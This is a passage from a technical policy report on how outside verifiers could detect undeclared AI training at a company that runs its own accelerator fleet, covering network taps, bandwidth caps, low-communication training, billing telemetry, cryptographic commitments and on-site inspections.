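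Heavy traffic inside a pod doesn't prove that the pod is training, because inference can also spread a model over many chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8i, which Google designed for serving models and for post-training (further training after a model's main run). Up to 1,152 of these chips form a pod. The pod's layout shortens the route between any two chips, because in many current models any chip may need to send data to any other.

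The number of racks exchanging data may be a better clue to training than the volume of traffic. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks can serve a trillion-parameter model, while its calculations for training the same model assume 8,000 racks. A verifier who found thousands of racks exchanging data in step would have good reason to suspect training.

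### Copying samples of the data

Baker and colleagues consider two places for network taps. A tap at the chip would have to handle terabytes a second on links to the chip's memory or to neighboring chips. Manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip, and some of the links are proprietary, so adding a tap would mean modifying some of the data center's most advanced hardware. A tap at the server or further out would handle around 100 GB/s on more modular and better documented equipment, but would capture less of what the chips are doing.

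Either kind would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to keep random samples or analyze the data as it passed. If every chip in the example fleet used its full 12.5 GB/s of data-center bandwidth, the taps would have to handle 1.25 petabytes a second. Keeping one byte in a million would still produce about 108 TB a day.

The operator may also encrypt traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could either give the keys to chips under its own supervision, which would decrypt the samples for analysis, or leave this encryption off during normal operation.

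The samples would include kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to compute. The verifier would rerun some of the kernels on chips that both sides trust, to check that each instruction does what the operator claims. It would then compare the kernels and other data with the code the operator declared, to prove that the cluster ran that code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe this last step as unsolved.

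The verifier could compare the declared code with captured network traffic in two ways. It could start from the code and work out what kernels and data should appear on the network, or start from the captured kernels and try to reconstruct the code. The first approach is easier with a trusted compiler, the program that turns code into kernels. But Google writes the TPU compiler and also decides what the chip's instructions mean, so the verifier would have more to verify for a TPU than for a chip from an independent supplier.

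A device that can send data as well as copy it could run a simpler check. It could fill most of a cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. Chips that return all the numbers have little memory left for an undeclared model.

Taps are most practical where the building connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every such link, including links to the operator's other sites. The operator stores the data, and the gateway sends the verifier only hashes, which are short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The verifier can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance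 of catching at least one.

Encryption is less of a problem here because data centers often decrypt outside traffic at a front-end server, and the gateway can go just behind it. The gateway makes it harder to take the results of secret work out of the building. But the hashes cover only traffic that enters or leaves, so the work itself could continue inside without leaving any trace in them.

The operator could also smuggle data out in its declared answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always produce exactly the same text, so a verifier has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in that variation. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case, and the leak would shrink if the operator had to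 make its outputs exactly reproducible. The design also depends on physical isolation to stop data from leaving by another route. The team has simulated the design in software but hasn't yet built the device.

### Capping the bandwidth

A physical limit on bandwidth could restrict training without anyone having to read the data. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center's chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Prompts and answers could still get through, but the groups couldn't exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors and security cameras would check that nobody had added a faster connection.

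Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. In ordinary training, each group has to send and receive an update about the size of the model every 6.2 seconds:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s each way.

A group that only serves the model needs about 85 KB/s for text, 1.5 million times less than a group that trains it. If better training methods let an operator exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, the training requirement falls to 13.1 MB/s. The proposed limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) would still slow such a run by a factor of about 100.

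An operator could try splitting the model by layers instead, so that each group passes intermediate results to the next, which can be much smaller than a full update. For a model designed to keep these results small, Scher and Thiergart calculate that the limit would allow 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

The cap would cause some practical problems. Loading Llama through a 1 Mb/s connection would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a fast mode for occasional use, perhaps once every 48 hours. The connection might be too slow for images and video. The limit for text also looks too low now. A group of 128 chips needs about 4 Mb/s if each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, half the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, and each token takes four bytes.

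In Google's data centers the cap would have to apply inside the pod, because a whole pod is big enough for a large run of its own. A group of two Ironwood cubes, or 128 chips, would need about 27 years to perform 10^26 operations. Google's software could cut the group off by turning the mirrors, but it could turn them back in milliseconds. An inspector would therefore have to unplug the fibers to other cubes, seal the sockets and slow down each chip's connection to the data-center network. Google would lose some of the efficiency it gains by serving models on larger pods.

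### Two buildings that train together

Most of these difficulties disappear if the verifier monitors only the cables between buildings. In conventional training across sites, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes it, the sites exchange updates after every batch of data, just as chips do within one building. Suppose two buildings train a model with a trillion parameters this way. At two bytes per parameter an update is 2 TB, and if the buildings exchange one every 10 seconds, each has to send

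2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 s = 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second,

or 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), and receive the same amount.

Now suppose the example fleet serves text at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, or 100 million in all. At four bytes per token, it needs

10^8 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 × 10^9 bits per second,

or 3.2 Gb/s. Training needs 500 times more, a difference that even a crude traffic counter would reveal.

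The gap between training and serving traffic is narrower in practice. Cankaya and colleagues note that streaming answers one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token. The fleet's text would then use about 160 Gb/s, a tenth of the training traffic. Serving can also involve more than text. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) finds that short conversations fit on ordinary network capacity, but long prompts and AI agents can require much more when several sites share the work.

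Developers can close the rest of the gap by training with less communication. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own data.
3. The sites compare their new weights with the old shared ones and average the differences.
4. A second optimization step uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues from there.

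With M sites, the average in step 3 is

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (old shared weights − site's weights after H steps).

If H is 500, the two buildings exchange 2 TB every 5,000 seconds instead of every 10 seconds. Their traffic falls to 3.2 Gb/s, the same as the traffic from the fleet's text without formatting.

### How far low-communication training has come

The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6.

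Small companies have used these methods to pool hardware over the internet. One of the largest such runs, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters and synchronized every 100 steps. At the end of 2025, the largest completed runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the biggest frontier models. Epoch AI expected bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than gathering enough chips, and thought frontier companies were unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. But a company trying to hide a run might accept the inefficiency, and Google already has enough chips.

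Google has also developed the method further. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s.

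*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes each once every 24 steps, so it sends one fragment at every step. The researchers made the fragments roughly equal in size to reduce peak bandwidth, which also removes the large periodic bursts that a verifier might look for. Compressing each number in an update from 16 bits to 4 increased the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but compressing to 2 bits increased it by 32 percent, so simple compression may not reduce traffic much further.

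With these settings, the trillion-parameter model in the example would need about 67 Gb/s, or 17 Gb/s with 4-bit updates. This is more than the fleet's text alone would need but well below the 160 Gb/s of a streaming service. A verifier who counted only bytes between the buildings could easily mistake the training for inference.

The method also makes it easier to train on spare capacity. In one experiment, the team began with four groups of chips and intermittently added up to twelve more, to simulate using idle machines at distant sites. Training took 38 percent less time and the model was about as good. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) studies how to schedule such exchanges on infrastructure that also serves customers. An operator would have ordinary reasons to share infrastructure this way, but doing so would mix the exchanges with declared traffic.

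These tests are still small by frontier standards. In direct comparisons, Decoupled DiLoCo matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers report that the method compares more favorably with ordinary training as models grow, which suggests that a verifier shouldn't rely on it failing at larger sizes.

Low-communication training is a much smaller problem for the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. A group of chips has to exchange an update as large as the model however few chips it has, but its text traffic shrinks with the number of chips. The whole example fleet sends 3.2 Gb/s of text, and a group of 128 chips sends 4 Mb/s. Synchronizing every 500 steps would still take about 780 times the group's text traffic, or about 200 times with 4-bit updates. The operator could save its updates for the connection's fast mode, but at 10 seconds per step, 48 hours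 is more than 17,000 steps. The published methods can therefore get around a traffic counter between buildings, but not a cap on small groups.

### Reinforcement learning looks partly like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the computation. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model. The machines generating attempts didn't have to wait for every update, because they could use a slightly outdated version of the model, often two to five updates old in this kind of training.

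A site that generates attempts sends out text, just like a site that serves customers, but its incoming traffic differs because it regularly needs new weights. If new weights for the trillion-parameter model in the example were sent out every 10 minutes, each site would receive about 27 Gb/s. A site that serves customers also receives new models from time to time, but probably not several times an hour. A verifier at the building's edge could look for these deliveries, and the 1 Mb/s cap would block them, since 2 TB would take 185 days to arrive.

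This clue disappears if the operator generates the attempts and updates the model in the same building. The choice of chip wouldn't help much either, since Google designed the TPU 8i for both jobs. Scher and Thiergart also point out that a cap wouldn't stop a finished model from writing synthetic training data for its successor. If that became the most compute-intensive part of development, most of the computation would pass as inference.

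### When the operator owns every cable

When a firm runs its own fleet, no outside cloud company keeps separate traffic records. Google designed the links inside its pods, the optical switches and Virgo, and its own Espresso software handles the traffic it exchanges with other networks. The firm under inspection supplies the traffic counts, switch settings, encryption keys and cable map. Even a verifier installing its own taps would need that map, or would have to trace the cables by hand to be sure it had covered every route.

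Telecommunications carriers may have useful records of the links between sites. A carrier that sells Google a connection should know where it ends, how much data it can carry and perhaps how much it has carried. If Google leases bare fiber and attaches its own equipment, the carrier may know little more than the route and the number of strands. Carrier records could show an unexpected link between two sites, or show that two sites had too little capacity between them for conventional joint training. They could rarely rule out low-communication training. It used 2 to 5 Gb/s, and Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can generally provide that much. Traffic between buildings on the same campus may never reach a carrier.

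Outside records could also help check declared inference. If Google said most of a building's chip-hours went to answering outside customers, those customers and their networks should have received a corresponding amount of traffic. But a carrier would struggle to separate encrypted AI answers from Google's video and search traffic, and it would have no record of the models Google uses internally.

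## Billing records and telemetry kept by the operator

A cloud company has to know which machines each customer used, and for how long, before it can bill them. This usage data, called billing telemetry, can link every chip to an account, a job and an hour, which no power meter or network tap can do. Google keeps similar records for its own teams, but it can edit those records.

### What Google already records

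Google schedules its computing with a system called Borg. Employees submit work as jobs, each with a name, an owner and a number of tasks, which are copies of one program running on different machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google stores every job submission, every task event and each task's detailed resource use in a searchable, read-only database, partly for "usage-based charging".

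Teams also buy quota, which entitles them to an amount of hardware at a given priority, typically for some months. A team planning a large high-priority training run would therefore leave a record before the run began. Quota is unlimited at the lowest priority, so a run that used only spare machines might leave no such record.

More recent papers describe similar records for AI hardware. Schneider and Mattia explain that nearly all of Google's machine-learning machines have a single owner, named on an internal tag. That makes it easy to link most TPUs to a team, but that team may run machines for others, as ML Infrastructure does. The verifier would then need the job records to find out who used them. Elsworth and colleagues did this kind of tracing for the Gemini app. They listed every model behind it, matched the models to job and machine identifiers, and tracked how long each machine was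 assigned to a job and how much of that time it was idle.

Google also records how many floating-point operations each TPU performs in every five-minute interval, and *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) uses this data to study the chips' carbon footprint. Adding up the intervals for the chips assigned to one job would give the number of operations the hardware performed for it, which is close to what a rule on training size requires. The count includes repeated operations and treats narrow and wide number formats alike. The study excludes machines with missing data, such as newly installed ones. This hardly affects an average carbon figure, but a verifier would want to look at those machines first.

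*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes how Google measures the productivity of its TPUs. One measure is the share of the fleet's total chip-time in which jobs had all the chips they needed. Another is the time a program would take at the chip's peak speed, divided by the time it actually took. The second is close to the model FLOP utilization that a verifier needs for compute accounting, and Google can calculate it for individual programs.

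These papers explain how Google measures its fleet but leave out most of the readings a verifier would want. Wongpanich and colleagues split the fleet into training, live serving and bulk inference, but they publish shares and normalized scores instead of chip-hours. Some of their charts compare kinds of work without naming them. Verma and colleagues say Google keeps a job's own logs "for a while" after the job ends, but they don't say how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that no major cloud company makes public its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing usage.

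### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company would protect the models on its machines, keep records of large customers, check what those customers claim to be doing and, if necessary, cut off their access.

The proposal relies mostly on data that cloud companies already have. For billing, they record what hardware a customer requested and how many hours it was used. For maintenance, they record power use and network traffic, and some also record how busy each chip is. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data. A customer can disguise a workload by changing its power use or traffic, but can hardly alter the billing record, because the cloud company creates it.

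The simplest check is to convert the customer's chip-hours into operations at an assumed utilization. This gives a rough ceiling on the size of any one training run, since the customer may have divided the time among several jobs. The cloud company could then ask the customer what the hardware was for, compare the answer with the pattern of activity on the chips, and investigate if they didn't match.

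Relying on the operator's records works because the cloud company and the customer are separate firms. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that supply computing power only to themselves, and argue that a company shouldn't escape them by calling its use internal. But they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, and name Google as an example of a company that builds data centers for its own products. They conclude that such firms need more outside scrutiny.

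Proposed measures include a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers. Compliance could be a condition of keeping an operating license or buying advanced chips. Proposals for cloud companies in general also include spot checks and a registry of chip sales and transfers.

Some of these measures would need changes to work on a firm that designs its own accelerators. A sales registry would miss TPUs that Google never sells, so it would have to start with deliveries from the factory. A threat to withhold advanced chips would have to involve Google's manufacturers, because Google doesn't buy its TPUs from another chip designer. Independence would be harder still to arrange, because moving Google's data centers into a subsidiary with separate accounts would achieve little if the same executives controlled both companies.

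### Why an invoice is better evidence than an internal charge

Suppose an AI developer rents accelerators for a run of 10^26 operations at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example fleet, so the bill is about $140 million. An invoice that left out half the hours would cost the cloud company about $70 million, and one that doubled them would overcharge the customer by about $140 million. Each side therefore has a strong reason to measure the usage itself and dispute mistakes that cost it money.

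The two companies could still agree on a false invoice. But the cloud company would presumably want the missing $70 million, so the companies would have to disguise that payment as something else. Both sets of accounts would then be false, and employees at either company could expose the arrangement.

Internal charges lack that protection. Schneider and Mattia describe Google's "Resource Economy", which calculates what each team owes for shared resources. If Google Ads pays $1,000 to an internal storage service that takes in $10,000 that day, Ads is assigned a tenth of the service's energy use. When only Google's own teams use a service, these payments add up to zero across the company, so charging a training run to the wrong team would leave Google's total profit unchanged.

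Internal charges help catch honest mistakes. A manager with a limited budget will probably complain about paying for 10,000 accelerators that another team used. But that manager would have less reason to complain if senior executives approved a false entry and increased the budget to cover it. Google also derives the charges from data on consumption and capacity, so an error in the usage log will carry over to the charge.

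Charges between subsidiaries in different countries are a partial exception. Tax authorities check these charges because the prices affect where the company pays tax, so a false entry could be costly even though both subsidiaries have the same owner.

### Customers who rent part of the fleet

Google's outside customers have their own invoices and usage logs. Suppose the operator of the example fleet reports that it rented out 10.8 million chip-hours in a month, or 15 percent of the total. The verifier could ask the customers for their records. If those added up to only 8 million chip-hours, the operator would have to explain the other 2.8 million, which it might have used itself.

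This check should become more useful as Google's TPU business grows. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing tied roughly $400 billion of computing commitments to TPUs, and that OpenAI plans to buy the chips. But such commitments are mostly promises about future use. To account for a particular month, the verifier needs to know how many chips the customer had that month, and in which building.

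Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies bill for some machines by the second or hour and reserve others for days or months. A bill for reserved machines shows how long they were available to the customer, who may have left them idle for part of that time. The customer's own job logs would help show when the machines were in use.

Chips that Google sells for use in a customer's building, such as the TPUs Tom's Hardware reports at Meta, are no longer part of the self-operated fleet. The verifier can use the buyer's delivery records to subtract them from the number of chips manufactured. Without those records, Google could claim to have sold chips it had kept.

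Some buildings also have an outside owner. Dina describes Google's guarantees of other companies' data center leases as a way of selling TPUs. The landlord and the tenant should each have a copy of the lease, which could help establish who occupies the building. If Google rents the space itself, the landlord may have electricity bills that Google didn't produce. None of these outsiders can confirm how Google used the chips it kept for its own teams.

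### A classifier that reads the chip's own counters

Utilization counters could help with that internal share if a verifier could trust them. The most thorough published test, in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), read nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs once a second. These measure how busy the processor and memory are, memory use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and from the host computer. They reveal nothing about the content of the model or its training data.

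The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier used 30-second windows of readings to decide whether the GPU was training a model, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It wrongly labeled about 3 percent of non-training work as training, so it might flag 3,000 chips at any moment if the whole example fleet were running inference.

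Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. They tried 20 families of disguise, including lowering the clock speed, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing a little training into a lot of inference. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others.

The evader was hardest to detect when it had a copy of the previous classifier. In one version, it ran the copy alongside its own work, trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 percent, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose above that. These attacks initially escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other attacks from the same round, it detected 87 percent of disguised full-model fine-tuning and 43 percent of disguised LoRA fine-tuning.

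Training spread across several GPUs was much easier to catch. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it, even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for rules on large runs, but the tests used single machines with no more than eight GPUs and didn't include TPUs.

All these results depend on accurate counter readings. A customer renting a GPU controls the programs that run on it but not the underlying system, so a cloud company can read the counters itself. But an operator that controls the whole system can send the verifier false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require protected counters, signed readings and a secure way to start the monitoring software. Google, the company under inspection, would normally design those protections for its own fleet. The 98.2 percent figure is therefore relevant when Google checks its customers, but can't be assumed to hold when a regulator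 checks Google.

An external power meter would make readings somewhat harder to fake. The researchers ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared one GPU's reported power with the reading from a wall meter. In ordinary use, the wall reading was about 70 to 80 watts higher because it included the rest of the computer and its power supply. Some methods of disguising a workload also kept the CPU busy. The GPU's counters didn't include this extra work, so the difference between the two readings rose to between 180 and 230 watts.

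A meter can check only the power readings, though. An operator could report every chip's true power and falsify the other eight counters to make training look like inference. The verifier would then have to show that real inference couldn't produce that combination of readings, which requires a good model of a chip that the operator designed.

### Fixing the records before checking them

An auditor can still learn something from records it doesn't trust, provided that the operator can't rewrite them after learning what the auditor will check. The operator can fix them in advance with a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from the records. It works as follows:

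1. At the end of each hour, the operator writes an entry for every chip, giving the job, the owner, the program and the declared purpose.
2. It adds a random number to each entry and calculates a hash of the result. The random number prevents anyone from working out the entry by guessing.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left.
4. It sends that final hash to the verifier, who stores it with the time of arrival.
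5. Later, the verifier picks entries at random. The operator reveals them, with enough of the other hashes to recalculate the final one.

If the operator has changed an entry, the final hash won't match. Checking an entry takes little data, even for a large fleet. The example fleet produces 72 million hourly entries a month. If the operator combined them all under one final hash, proving that a single entry belonged to the set would take 27 other hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

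A commitment can't prove that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. An operator that labels a training job as inference from the start will pass every hash check. But it has to decide on its false account within the hour, before it knows which entries the verifier will choose, and then keep to it.

The operator might also keep one set of records for the verifier and another for running the business. Google uses its job data to charge teams, find faults and plan capacity, so falsifying the working records would cause problems elsewhere in the company. An auditor would be safer taking entries directly from the system that holds those working records than accepting a report prepared for the inspection.

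Financial records can help check that the list of chips is complete. Google pays outside manufacturers for its TPUs, so there are invoices from other companies for the hardware, though none for Google's internal use of it. Google then depreciates the hardware, meaning it spreads the cost over the equipment's expected life. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* assumes six years for AI machines. If each accelerator in the example fleet cost $20,000 (an invented price), the fleet would cost $2 billion and depreciate by about $28 million a month. A monthly charge 10 percent higher would suggest another 10,000 accelerators, or other equipment that the operator should be able to identify.

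The published accounts combine accelerators with too much other equipment for an auditor to count the chips from them. The auditor would need the detailed asset register, preferably with serial numbers. False entries there could bring penalties from tax authorities and securities regulators, so the operator has a reason to keep the register accurate that it doesn't have for its job labels. The register can show how many chips the firm owns but not what they did, because a chip depreciates whether it is training a model or sitting in a storeroom.

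### One month of the example fleet

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the example fleet contains 100,000 accelerators. Over 30 days they provide

100,000 × 720 hours = 72 million chip-hours.

The operator's records might divide them like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented to outside customers | 10.8 million | 15% | Customers' invoices and logs |
| Inference for the operator's own products | 36.0 million | 50% | Operator's job records |
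| Declared training | 14.4 million | 20% | Operator's job records |
| Idle or under repair | 7.2 million | 10% | Operator's maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 3.6 million | 5% | None |

The unexplained chip-hours are equivalent to 5,000 accelerators running all month. If the operator used them for training at 40 percent utilization, they could perform

3.6 × 10^6 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 operations.

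That is about 16 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* puts at 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Two months at that rate would slightly exceed the European threshold of 10^25, and reaching 10^26 would take more than 19 months. A remainder of 5 percent therefore rules out a very large run in any one month, but not over two years.

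The remainder may have an innocent explanation, such as failed machines that stopped reporting. Metered energy offers a partial check. Assuming idle chips draw a little under a quarter of full power, the unexplained chips would have used about 2.5 GWh less if idle than if busy, which is about 4 percent of the energy used by the computing equipment. A good meter can measure a difference of that size, but the verifier would also have to know the energy used by all the declared work to within a few percent.

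False labels on the other 95 percent, or 68.4 million chip-hours, could hide far more. At the same utilization, those chip-hours are enough for 9.8 × 10^25 operations, almost the old American threshold in one month. Customers' records help guard against false labels on 10.8 million of them. The labels on the other 57.6 million, enough for 8.3 × 10^25 operations, depend mainly on the operator's word. If a fifth of the operator's declared inference were actually secret training, that training would have 7.2 million chip-hours, enough to pass the European threshold within the month, and the totals in the table would still add up.

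Reducing the unexplained share from 5 percent to 1 percent would not help detect mislabeled work. The auditor has to test the labels by re-executing a sample of the declared work. The sample has to be chosen by chip-hour instead of by job, because otherwise one very large job could easily be missed among thousands of small ones.

In this example, the false entries make up 7.2 million of the 50.4 million chip-hours that the operator declared as its own inference or training, or one in seven. The chance that 20 random selections would miss all of them is

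(6 ÷ 7)^20 ≈ 0.05,

so the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one. Spreading the secret run over a year would barely help the operator. Each selection would be less likely to hit a false entry, but at 20 a month there would be 240 selections, and the chance of hitting at least one would still be about 94 percent.

An auditor may select a false entry without exposing it, because re-execution can fail when the hardware or the operator's software isn't trustworthy. If re-execution exposed only half of the false entries it tested, 20 selections would catch the operator 77 percent of the time. Re-execution would also miss work with an accurate but incomplete label. For example, a job that generates attempts for reinforcement learning is accurately labeled as inference, so the auditor would have to find out where its output went.

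The operator would have to keep the program, the model's weights and the input data for every job until the auditor had chosen which jobs to check. For inference, the input includes what users typed. Google would therefore have to store many private conversations for longer than it otherwise might, or let the auditor choose within hours of each job.

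## How outsiders would measure, inspect and audit

Checking a sample of the operator's records helps only if the list of chips is complete and the verifier has some measurements that the operator can't edit. Baker and colleagues describe most of what an audit would need to meet both conditions. They borrow many of their methods from the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, who work inside facilities whose owners may be hiding something. The procedure is still a proposal, because engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the devices it would need.

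The two sides would agree on a list of sites and chips, install instruments, protect and read them, and resolve any discrepancies. The table shows one way to divide control, based largely on arrangements that Baker and colleagues suggest.

| Item | Who owns it | Who can touch it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sites and chips | Operator writes it; verifier keeps dated copies | Operator can add entries but can't erase old ones | A rack on the floor that isn't on the list |
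| Power and water meters | Verifier | Verifier's technicians, with the operator watching | A reading that conflicts with nearby meters |
| Seals and cameras | Verifier | Verifier; operator only in an emergency, which it must report | A broken seal or missing footage |
| Stored readings | Verifier, on a machine at the site | Both sides together | A gap in the data |
| Computer that analyzes the readings | Verifier | Verifier's staff, in a room the operator guards | More data leaving the room than agreed |

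### Agreeing on the list

The operator declares its sites and the chips at each one, ideally by serial number, and inspectors visit to count them. Scher and Thiergart point out that this could begin immediately. It requires access to the buildings, people to count the chips, and cameras to check that the chips stay there. A fleet of 100,000 TPUs would fill about 1,560 racks, so a small team could count every rack and open a random sample.

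To find missing chips, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the operator's list and look for those chips on the floor. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, 300 random picks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This check can't find chips that the operator left off the list, so inspectors also have to pick places on the floor and check that the chips there are listed.

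Inspectors also have to know they have seen the whole facility. IAEA inspectors compare a facility with its design, sometimes while it is under construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. In a finished building, inspectors could follow the power cables and cooling pipes, since a hidden room full of accelerators would need both.

The list of data centers to audit should include those that the operator doesn't describe as AI sites. Google has many buildings for search, video and storage, and 10,000 TPUs would take up only about 160 racks in one of them. An audit limited to declared AI buildings would miss those racks.

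An operator could also move chips between visits. If it had hidden 10,000 chips, it could let inspectors count another 10,000 at one site, then truck those to the next site to be counted again. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or by putting numbered seals on the racks and cameras at the loading docks. Power meters also help, because they keep recording between visits. Removing 10,000 busy chips from the example fleet would lower its computing load by 9 MW. The operator could draw the same power with electric heaters, but it would have to hide them from the next unannounced inspection.

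### Installing meters that both sides accept

The verifier should own the meters, but a device wired into the operator's switchboards could be used to spy on the company or cause a power failure. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and that the operator scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The IAEA also lets facility owners inspect a random sample of its measuring devices.

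Suppose the example fleet needs 40 meters. The verifier could deliver 50 and let the operator choose ten to dismantle. If ten of the 50 contained a hidden transmitter, the operator would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 20 percent. Sampling is therefore a better defense against widespread spying than against one sabotaged device, so the operator would also want to scan every meter and keep them all off the internet.

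There seems to be no published cost estimate for a complete audit. The meters would probably be cheap compared with the data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a typical AI site at about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for the example fleet. If each of the 40 meters cost $25,000 to buy and install (an invented price), the total would be $1 million. If installing them meant switching off the whole fleet for four hours, that would cost another $800,000 at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, although the operator could avoid most of this by fitting the meters during construction or planned maintenance. Inspectors and secure computers for rerunning work would add continuing costs.

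### Seals, cameras and hidden power

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a box, whereas a tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to prevent them from getting in or changing anything. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proof enclosures much harder to build. For a power meter, evidence of tampering may be enough, provided that inspectors check a random sample of seals on each visit so the operator can't know which ones are safe to break.

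Electricians sometimes have to open a switchboard urgently, so the meter should sit in its own sealed box. The operator could still break a seal when necessary, because blocking an emergency repair would be dangerous. Unexplained breaks would make the seals worthless, so the operator would report each one within hours and leave the damaged seal for the inspectors. The inspectors would then compare the report with the camera footage and the readings from meters on either side.

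Data centers already have security cameras, but the operator controls the recordings. The IAEA uses tamper-evident cameras and checks them on site, and Baker and colleagues propose similar ones for data centers. The cameras would probably work best at loading docks, meter boxes and cable entrances, and they don't have to face screens or people's desks.

Even a perfectly sealed meter can't measure power that reaches the chips through a hidden cable or from an unmetered generator. Heat readings may expose the extra power, and public records can help inspectors find the generators. According to Epoch AI, data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Inspectors could compare the permits with the generators they find, then meter each generator's output.

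Fuel use could also reveal hidden accelerators. Running 10,000 of them for 30 days would take about 6,500 megawatt-hours, even without cooling. At roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, a diesel generator would burn 1.6 million liters, or about 50 tanker loads. A pipeline-fed gas turbine would be less conspicuous, but the gas supplier would have a record of the fuel.

### Reading the meters and settling discrepancies

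IAEA inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision. Baker and colleagues recommend the same approach for data centers because sending the readings off site could create security problems. The readings have to be frequent enough, or random enough, that the operator can't reduce its activity just before each one.

Detecting the rhythm of training requires about two readings a second. At eight bytes per reading, 40 meters would produce only 1.7 gigabytes a month. A sealed machine at the site could store everything and release a hash of the data every hour, so that neither side could later change the data unnoticed. Inspectors would collect the results on their visits.

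Suppose for three nights the incoming meter shows 100 MW, while the meters on the computers, cooling equipment and other known loads add up to 94 MW. The missing 6 MW is enough to power about 6,700 accelerators. The verifier should start by asking the operator for an explanation. Baker and colleagues cite the permanent consultative commissions in arms control agreements as a useful model for such inquiries. The operator might say it was charging a large battery, which the verifier could check from the battery's own meter.

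If that explanation failed, the verifier could trace the cables, recount the racks and sample more of the work done on those nights. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory, which it describes as "time consuming and costly". An honest operator therefore has a reason to keep its records in order.

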